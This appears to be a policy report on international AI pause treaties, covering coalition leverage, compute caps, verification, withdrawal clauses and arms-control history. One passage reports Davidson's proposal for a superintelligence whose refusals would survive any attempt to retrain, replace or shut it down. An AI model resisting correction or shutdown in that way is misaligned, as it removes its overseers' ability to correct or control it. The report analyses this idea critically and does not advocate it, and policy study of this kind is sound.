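
A coalition that threatened to cut off the United States would risk losing its main AI supplier. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If Washington deliberately restricted coalition members' access, their companies could lose leading models overnight.

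Even projects intended to reduce this dependence rely on American hardware. Japan's Noetra initiative is building models for robots and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it is exposed to American export rules. Brookings expects that even a much milder middle-power effort, limited to joint investment and purchasing, could lead the United States to restrict chips, tighten cloud contracts or use its security relationships to apply pressure.

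American companies also depend on middle powers for lithography machines and optics from Europe, memory from South Korea, and materials and production equipment from Japan. Under the middle-power agreement, members would use these supplies as leverage. Brookings advises against that because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers should be trying to avoid. It prefers that they jointly build enough capacity to preserve some choice.

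The agreement addresses dependence by having members act together, and only once they have some leverage. That helps a small country that would otherwise face retaliation alone. But it doesn't replace the models and chips that members would lose, so they would need stockpiles and substitutes before activation. Chinese models with downloadable weights could replace some of the lost models, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a company already holds. Relying on them would be awkward, though, under a treaty that penalises China for developing them.

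### Whether the threat would start a war

The same LessWrong reader doubted there was enough time, arguing that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. Amadori agreed this was reasonable and said it was why the agreement includes a right of self-defence. He hoped that harsh economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers became "more serious with their military deterrence", which he thought had a good chance of working.

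That reply addresses the doubt about sanctions by relying more on force, which raises the risk of war. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre would invite retaliation from a far stronger military. The threat might also lead a superpower to hide or defend its data centres, or to hurry to finish before anyone could strike.

The drafters could reply that a race to superintelligence is dangerous too, and that clear red lines make an accidental war less likely than improvised threats would. The comparison is fair if leaders believe that losing the race, or winning it badly, could destroy their country. A government that thinks this risk is remote would accept an immediate danger to avoid a speculative one. Other middle powers, worried mainly about their sovereignty, might prefer to build their own deterrent weapons, because a coalition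 with military obligations would also reduce their independence somewhat.

Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, but says using it would be "economically suicidal". He wants AI safety advocates in these countries to work on defences against misuse, economic resilience and national AI strategy. If middle powers first became stronger by pursuing their own interests, he thinks they might later be able to influence how the superpowers develop AI. The drafters would reply that it may be too late by then.

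### Forethought's alternative: help the United States, for a price

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, also wants middle powers to use their leverage while they have it. But he advises them to help the United States beat China and, in return, to demand continued access to frontier AI. He is writing mainly for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

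In the first stage, these countries would try to stay economically and militarily strong while AI advances. They would ask for access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and for comparable access for their armed forces. To secure this, they could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. Davidson thinks access alone might keep them prosperous. To produce most of its value, AI needs factories, workers and local knowledge, and much of this is outside the United States. Competition between AI companies could also keep prices down.

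The United States might take the help and then withdraw the access. Davidson argues that middle powers need a credible alternative, and the only one he sees is being willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, they could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

The second stage is a fallback in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown, which Davidson thinks the United States might refuse. They would then ask for superintelligence that refuses to help any country crush another, though the United States could still become as rich as it liked. To be binding, the AI's refusal would have to survive every American attempt to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean permanently giving the AI some political and military power.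 Davidson acknowledges that this might "seem insane" to the United States and would be very hard to verify.

Davidson's plan is easier to begin because one country can negotiate for access or build a data centre without assembling a coalition that makes up a fifth of the world economy. The plan's first steps also suit the US government, and it requires less of governments that don't expect a catastrophe.

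However, the plan mainly addresses the danger that the United States will control superintelligence and use it against others. If developers lose control of a superintelligence, a country with guaranteed access to American AI is no safer than one without it. Supplying chips would also speed up the race, and moving them to China would narrow the gap between the two competitors. The plan's last resort, destroying American data centres, carries much the same risk of war as the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal.

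The two plans would use the same assets for opposite purposes. A government that has pledged its chip exports to Washington cannot also threaten to withhold them from both superpowers. In 2026, most official choices were closer to Davidson's first stage. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to a reliable supply chain and describes AI as "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity". The European Union joined in late June, after France initially objected.

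### What Britain and other governments have done

No government appears to have signed a commitment to restrain AI that takes effect once the great powers join or a coalition reaches a set size. Calls for a ban or moratorium have come mainly from individual legislators and are best documented in Britain.

In early 2025, Britain declined to sign the leaders' declaration at the Paris AI summit. In a letter to a peer, a minister explained that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance (Twycross, 2025). The declaration was not a pause agreement, so Britain's refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

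In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not adopt the idea. She argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and deploying AI, according to Hersey (2026) in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*.

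On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the bill would create criminal offences, restrict precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban. Britain would impose its own ban first and then negotiate with other countries, the same order that PauseAI wants for the United States. The ban would affect at least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

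*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. The letter, published by ControlAI, also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to build "a coalition of the willing" and pursue an international agreement. This request is similar in aim to the middle-power plan, but asking for a coalition is a much smaller step than accepting its sanctions. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support.

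Lord Goldsmith, one of the signatories, also asked the Foreign Office about its talks with other governments on superintelligence. The reply of 28 September, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited cooperation between AI safety institutes and an international testing network that Britain chairs, but mentioned no negotiations on a ban.

By November, Burnham was speaking with more urgency. On the 30th, he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning, made with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

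Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain would try to agree during its G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

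The proposal contains no compute threshold, pause or penalty for countries that stay out. It could still help a later treaty, because any pause would need independent inspection. Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham about the proposal, raised Anthropic's recent redaction of an evaluator's evidence. Agreeing on inspection in principle would leave a difficult argument over access.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. This is the nearest Britain has come to a conditional commitment, but it is weak because the government has not promised to accept any particular limit if other states do, or named the states it is waiting for.

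The European Union and the G20 countries other than the United States and China hold roughly 44% of world GDP at market rates and 39% of world population. They could meet both of the middle-power agreement's thresholds about twice over. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain has chosen a forum where either superpower can block a deal. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Burnham's effort needs both superpowers on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

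## The period between signing and activation

A treaty that takes effect only when a rival joins may not enter into force for years. The Kyoto Protocol took almost seven years, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty. Until an AI treaty's limits start, signatories can keep training larger models, and better algorithms steadily weaken the limit in the text.

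### What a signatory already owes

Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) forbids acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. A state that has signed but not ratified must follow this rule until it makes clear it will not join. A state that has ratified must follow it until the treaty takes effect, provided that this is "not unduly delayed".

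The Convention doesn't say how long is too long. In the Geneva example, the United States ratifies by the end of 2028. If China kept everyone waiting until 2035, American lawyers could argue that the duty had lapsed. Oddly, a state that had only signed could not use this argument, because the time limit applies only to states that have ratified. It would have to announce that it was not going to join. (The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention itself, though it accepts much of it as customary law.)

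Training a very large model during the wait would probably not breach Article 18. The article covers only acts that defeat a treaty's purpose, not everything the treaty will later ban. Otherwise signing would have the same effect as entry into force. An American company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 could still stop in 2030, and the ban would apply to every later run.

Whether a training run before activation breaches a signatory's obligations also depends on how the treaty describes its purpose. MIRI's *Tentative Draft*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, aims to prevent superintelligence. A run that produced superintelligence would defeat that purpose, so it would be a clear breach. If a run only came close, governments would argue about how close, and one company would hold most of the evidence.

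Hiding chips in secret sites or destroying sales records would be harder to defend than a training run, because either could make the later ban impossible to verify, and stopping alone wouldn't repair that damage. Drafters could avoid some of these disputes by listing in the treaty the acts they think would defeat its purpose.

States can also apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it some other way. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to join. States applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for more than forty years.

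If states applied an AI training ban provisionally, each would again fear stopping alone, unless both leading states started on the same day. Applying only the chip registers, trial inspections and reviews of the compute threshold would require much less of them. States can easily end provisional application, so it is a weak guarantee, but this also makes it easier for a nervous government to accept.

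### The rush before the limits start

In the Geneva example, everyone knows from 1 March 2030 that the ban will start on 30 May. In those ninety days, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed could train a model using almost 4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 400 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

A pause tends to keep developers in the order they held when it began. If members can keep their existing models, a lead of a few months at the start could last as long as the pause does. Each side therefore gains from one more large training run before the pause begins, whatever the other does. If both make that run, neither gains ground on the other, and both enter the pause closer to the danger it is meant to prevent.

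It is hard to know how much a deadline would speed things up, since the leading companies are already racing. Its main effect might be to shift their chips from serving customers and safety research to training one last model. A visible rush could also keep the treaty from taking effect, because a government that saw its rival racing through the waiting period might refuse to ratify.

Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty normally doesn't apply to acts completed before it took effect. Drafters who want to remove the reward for rushing to finish work before that date therefore have to state in the text that the treaty covers earlier acts.

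| Rule | What happens to a 10²⁶ FLOP model from the waiting period | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models stay legal, with a cap on further training (MIRI) | Its owner can keep using it, but each further training run is limited to 10²³ FLOP | The owner keeps its lead |
| Ban on possessing or using models above the limit (Miotti) | Its owner must give it up | People also lose models they already use |
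| Ban on large models trained after signature | Its owner must give it up, but older models stay legal | Inspectors must establish when each model was trained |
| Freeze on large training runs from signature | Nobody may train it | The freeze starts before inspections do |

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol used something like the third rule. They fixed 1986 as the base year, so a country could not raise its allowance by using more of the chemicals between signing and activation.

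A freeze is better if the main fear is loss of control, because it prevents the dangerous model from being built. It could also start quickly, because Article 12 of the Vienna Convention lets a signature bind a state without ratification if the treaty says so, although a country's own law may limit what its leader can promise. The American and Chinese presidents could sign a short freeze together while their legislatures considered the full treaty. If the freeze expired after a year, neither country could hold the other back indefinitely by delaying ratification.

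### How a compute cap goes out of date

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 AI tests into a single scale of ability. They used families of similar models to estimate how much ability improves with more compute, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

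Over two years, that compounds to a factor of 36. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. To hold the permitted capability constant, members would have to cut the cap to about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Cap that keeps ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
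| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Ninefold | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

The rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues estimated about ninefold when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. Estimates from their main method ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on the family of models.

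They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many advances help only at large scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimated 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If that is right, a low cap would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests, because it would keep training runs below the sizes where new methods help most. But a 10²⁴ FLOP run is large by the standards of that period, so it would probably still benefit from many of those methods.

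MIRI's ban on research into better algorithms should slow the decay once the treaty is in force, but that research can continue at full speed until then.

### The compute behind recent Claude models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of these models set new performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run.

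That figure is 100 times MIRI's limit. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell sixfold a year, it would drop to the limit in about two and a half years. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 that took effect in mid-2029 would then allow developers to train new models as capable as most of the Claude models of 2026. Many of those used considerably less than 10²⁶, so developers could match them within the limit sooner.

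Domestic laws have the same problem. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, and that Anthropic has since June urged a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that matching it with newer methods would still take about 10²⁶. If so, a cap of 10²⁴ would have stopped such a model in 2026. A third user thought the main effect was to make secret projects easier, so a pause could not last as long. This seems the more serious problem, since a secret project has to hide fewer chips each year.

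Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Counting a country's chips would therefore remain useful even if a cap on single training runs stopped working.

### Ways to revise the threshold

The *Tentative Draft* treats a change in the compute threshold as a technical matter, so the change doesn't need every member's consent. The agency can test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new limits. If the executive council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides.

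*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators lower the threshold whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

Before the treaty takes effect, members could provisionally apply a review procedure like these. Alternatively, the treaty could lower the cap automatically each year from the date of signature. This needs no vote, but it writes a guess about algorithmic progress into the treaty. If the cap fell sixfold each year while algorithms improved only twofold, the cap would be nine times too strict after two years.

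Negotiators could also choose a measure that doesn't go out of date in this way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because it applies to the result of training rather than the compute used.

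Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining loss than its o3 model, but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's index of ability, 149 to 137. A limit on loss could therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of finished models, measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, and outside evaluators based at the companies.

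That would describe a model's abilities better than compute does, but rival states would have to show each other far more.

### Confirming that a rival has really joined

A deposited ratification proves that a state has accepted the treaty, but not that its data centres have changed their operations. The *Tentative Draft* has members check for those changes in several ways.

Each member sends the agency a register of every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, giving the location, number and type of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The member updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies that they have been destroyed, so a member can't write chips off and then use them elsewhere.

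Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower reports to find undeclared chips. If members suspect a secret site and the council approves a challenge inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the council changes the number.

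Finding the chips is easier than learning what they are being used for, because the same cluster can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. Inspectors could monitor its power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of its declared work on the agency's own computers to see whether the results match. If these checks don't give enough assurance, the *Tentative Draft* requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off.

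| Method | What it can show | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Usable now, but weaker for small or disguised sites |
| Chip registers and counts on site | Whether the declared chips are present | Usable now, but misses undeclared chips |
| Inspectors confirming that chips are off | That a cluster is doing no work | Usable now, at the cost of all legitimate use |
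| Audits of companies' computing logs | How much compute goes into AI research | Possible in basic form, but not yet robust against cheating |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a cluster did what its owner said | Needs more work to protect secrets and catch omissions |
| Limits built into chips | Whether chips can do banned work at all | Still largely research |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, examine audits of computing logs. Each company would record the purpose and chip-hours of every job, and an independent auditor would check the records. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not a result from trials between hostile governments.

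Companies are starting to give outsiders some of the necessary access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. But admitting evaluators it has chosen is a much smaller step than admitting Chinese inspectors.

Limits built into chips would require less access, since they could prevent a chip from joining a large cluster or from working without a valid licence. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged in September 2025 that mechanisms requiring hardware changes were not ready to deploy. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access and later use chip-based tools for some of their work. A treaty that needed these tools before it could start would be delayed until they were ready,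 even if legislatures had already ratified it.

Inspection also becomes harder as the compute cap decays. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so leaving such small groups unmonitored carries little risk. If members had to cut the cap to 2.8 × 10²², the same chips would reach it in about six weeks. To restore the four-year margin, members would have to monitor any group with more than about half the power of one H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says more generally that monitoring must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or keep expanding.

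### Starting in stages

Breaking a pause into smaller steps limits what a state can lose by trusting its rival. In the two-state game with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a state that pauses while the other builds gets −14. If the two states split the pause into seven equal steps, and take each step only after inspectors confirm that both have completed the previous one, a state that is cheated on one step loses only 2.

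Cheating early also stops being worthwhile. A state that cheated on the first step would gain about 0.7, but if the agreement then collapsed, it would lose about 3.9 from racing over the other six. Cheating becomes worthwhile again on the last two steps, when the state has too little of the agreement left to lose, so the treaty still needs penalties. The calculation also assumes that the danger and the advantage are spread evenly across the steps. If one final training run could produce superintelligence, almost everything would depend on the last step.

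The sequence in MIRI's May 2026 summary follows this logic, with chip tracking and warnings first, joint trials of inspections next and the ban last. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, one of the precedents cited on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, also linked one side's steps to the other's. Iran received sanctions relief in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that it had carried out its first commitments.

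The steps are less carefully ordered in MIRI's full texts. The training ban would apply from the first day, but states would have 120 days from then to gather and register their chips. For up to four months, each side would be bound by the ban without a full account of the other's chips.

Drafters could close this gap by delaying the ban until inspectors had confirmed both registers. If either government missed the deadline, neither would have to stop training. Drafters could also start the 120 days at signature by applying the chip rules provisionally, so that the checks were in place by the last ratification. Military planners might resist this because each state would learn where its rival's data centres were before either had accepted a limit. The agency could reduce the risk by keeping each register confidential until it had received both.

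The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an equal step. If each switched off 10% of its large clusters at a time, the country with more chips would keep its relative lead. The country with fewer chips would run out first if both switched off the same number. Washington would presumably favour equal percentages, while Beijing might ask the United States to make larger cuts at the start.

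*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be good for the United States to start with domestic limits and then try to extend them to other countries. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, the game exaggerates what the leader loses by moving first. But this effect shrinks as China catches up, so a domestic first stage would work best if it were short or had a fixed review date.

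## Withdrawal and suspension when a rival breaks or stays outside the limits

Once an AI treaty is in force, a rival can undermine it by joining and cheating, or by staying outside and training whatever AI systems it likes. Under international law, a member's cheating gives the other members grounds to stop complying. A state that never joined has no obligations under the treaty to break, so its behaviour usually doesn't release members from theirs unless the treaty says so.

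Governments have protected themselves in several ways.

| Legal tool | What triggers it | What happens to the limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A state decides that its "supreme interests" are at risk | They end for that state after a notice period | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 |
| Suspension | Another member commits a serious breach | They stop applying to the injured state, but the treaty survives | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2019 |
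| Escalator clause | An outsider exceeds the limits | Members may exceed them too | London Naval Treaty, 1938 |
| Reservation | An enemy breaks the rule | The duty toward that enemy ends | Geneva Protocol, 1925 |

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* sets the general rule on suspension. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend the treaty or end it. A breach is material if it amounts to rejecting the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run far above the compute threshold would be a material breach, but a state filing its chip register a week late would hardly count.

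If a treaty has more than two parties, those not in breach can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. One of them can also suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes every member's position. That exception suits an AI pause, because a secret training run in one country could endanger all the others. The Convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of "special urgency".

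Article 60 does not help against a state outside the treaty. Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that this might cover an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. But the change must be one the parties did not foresee, and the drafters of an AI treaty would foresee this one. A government worried about outsiders would therefore want an explicit withdrawal clause.

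### Matching an outsider

Naval powers wrote such a clause in the 1930s. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan's notice alone ended the treaty for all parties two years later. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement in London, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches.

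Under a participation condition, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had pressed for the 14-inch limit, largely to save money, and had already designed its King George V class around it, according to the naval-history site Navy General Board. Britain had acted on the limit before knowing whether Japan would accept it, and those ships kept their 14-inch guns.

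A separate escalator clause let a member depart from the limits on the ships themselves, as far as its security required, if an outsider built a vessel above those limits. The member first had to notify the other members and consult them for three months. In February 1938 Japan refused to reveal its building plans. The three members invoked the clause at the end of March, and on 30 June they raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons.

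Their guess was too low. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, the previous November. Still, the clause let the members respond to Japan without abandoning their limits on one another, and they kept some of those limits until war broke out in 1939.

An AI treaty could do the same with compute. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and an outsider trains a model with 10²⁵. Members could then train with up to 10²⁵ too, and inspections would continue. Miotti's draft and MIRI's both let members revise the threshold, but neither ties the revision to what outsiders do.

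An escalator clause, which lets members exceed the limits when an outsider does, is useful if members fear falling behind but a poor answer to the risk of losing control of AI. Matching a rival's dangerous model restores the balance, as matching its battleship would, but it also doubles the number of projects that might lose control. Members would also need solid evidence about the outsider before using the clause, since a government under pressure from its own companies might be quick to believe a rumour of a large foreign training run.

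### Ending a duty toward one enemy

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war. France, Britain and the Soviet Union joined with reservations under which the ban would bind them only toward states that had also joined, and would stop binding them toward any enemy whose forces or allies violated it.

These reservations turned the Protocol into something close to a promise not to use gas first. The major powers kept stockpiles so that they could retaliate, and in the Second World War they did not use gas against each other on European battlefields. Fear of retaliation is a common explanation, though probably not the only one. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Ethiopia was free to reply in kind, but it had no gas, so the right to retaliate did not protect it.

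This kind of reservation does not fit AI well. An army can use gas against only one enemy, but a company can't train a frontier model against China alone. A reservation that released the United States from its duty toward China would in practice release it from the whole limit, which would affect every other member. It would work much like suspension under Article 60, except that the government would have announced it in advance.

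The Protocol also shows why members might want to keep their chips during a pause. A state that had given them up could not respond in kind to a breach of the pause, just as Ethiopia could not respond in kind to a breach of the Protocol.

### How three nuclear agreements ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. Finke recounts that President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue" states, so the US left because of threats from outside the treaty. It did not accuse Russia of cheating.

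Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty freed the United States to install interceptors in Alaska from 2004. It also ended START II, which Russia had tied to the ABM Treaty. Although the withdrawal was lawful, Russia spent years responding to it. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations because of the alleged breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations in reply. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would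 have banned.

Suspending the treaty freed the United States from its limits during the notice period. But the United States had taken almost five years to move from publicly accusing another member of cheating to suspending. China, which had never been a party, had built many missiles in the banned range, and American officials gave this as a further reason to leave.

New START, signed in 2010, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice. Instead, in February 2023, it announced that it was suspending the treaty, alleging that the United States had not complied. It refused inspections and stopped sharing data, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld some of its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

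Russia's choice to suspend inspections while promising to respect the cap is a worrying model for AI. When inspections stop, satellites can still give a rough count of missile silos and submarines. If China or the United States did the same under an AI treaty, outsiders could see that country's data centres from above but not what the chips inside were doing. Negotiators could avoid this by writing into the treaty that suspending inspections counts as suspending the limits too, which would free the other side to respond.

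### What the AI drafts require of a state that leaves

Miotti takes the withdrawal clause almost word for word from arms control treaties. A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must state those events in its notice, and its withdrawal takes effect six months later. After leaving, it keeps its chips and has no further obligations.

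MIRI's terms are much harsher. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the same test of supreme interests but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster large enough to need registering. After leaving, it faces the same threat of sabotage or air strikes as any other outsider if members have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

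MIRI's November 2025 draft keeps these terms to make leaving difficult. According to its commentary, if one country left to race, others might follow. MIRI also expects leaving to have little appeal because outsiders would be short of chips.

A great power would have trouble accepting this. By the time a government wanted to leave, much of its economy and perhaps its armed forces might depend on existing models running on the chips it had to surrender. The United States and China have their own chip industries, so each would be better off never joining than joining and leaving on these terms. They are also the only council members in the November version, so each would help supervise the other's disarmament.

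The terms also make no exception for a member that leaves because its rival cheated. Under a literal reading, if China broke the cap and the United States withdrew in response, the United States would have to disable its own clusters when it most needed them. The United States would presumably suspend the agreement under Article 60 instead. A government considering whether to sign would want the text to state that right.

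Enforcement is also doubtful, because the handover depends on the cooperation of a state that has already decided to leave. The United States or China would be even harder to coerce than North Korea was after it left the NPT. MIRI's commentary lists ways to enforce the clause, such as kill switches in each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several members renew their licences, or data centres in third countries. These would remove the need for the departing state's cooperation, but the United States and China would have to accept more vulnerability as soon as they joined.

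Drafters could at least close one loophole that North Korea found in the NPT. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends or cancels its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

### How long six or twelve months is

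Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. A six-month notice period is nearly as long as that lead, and a twelve-month period is much longer.

Withdrawal protects a state only if it can restart before a cheating rival overtakes it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, so it slows as it closes the gap and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, however, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

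Suppose the follower begins a secret programme after one year and the leader finds out the same day. If the leader must give twelve months' notice before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader more than three months before the notice expires. Six months' notice would be short enough to prevent this after one year, but not after two. Any delay in detection gives the follower more time under either notice period.

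Gan then asks whether both countries would keep paying for the inspections that deter cheating. The less time a country has to respond, the more intensive the inspections must be, and at some point they cost more than the pause is worth. The table uses the model's main example. The last three rows apply the model's formula to the notice periods that Finke, Miotti and MIRI propose, assuming the injured state must wait out the notice.

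| Wait before the injured state may restart | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| 1 month | 14.8 |
| 2 months | 10.9 |
| 4 months (Finke) | About 4 |
| 6 months (Miotti) | Not even at the start |
| 12 months (MIRI) | Not even at the start |

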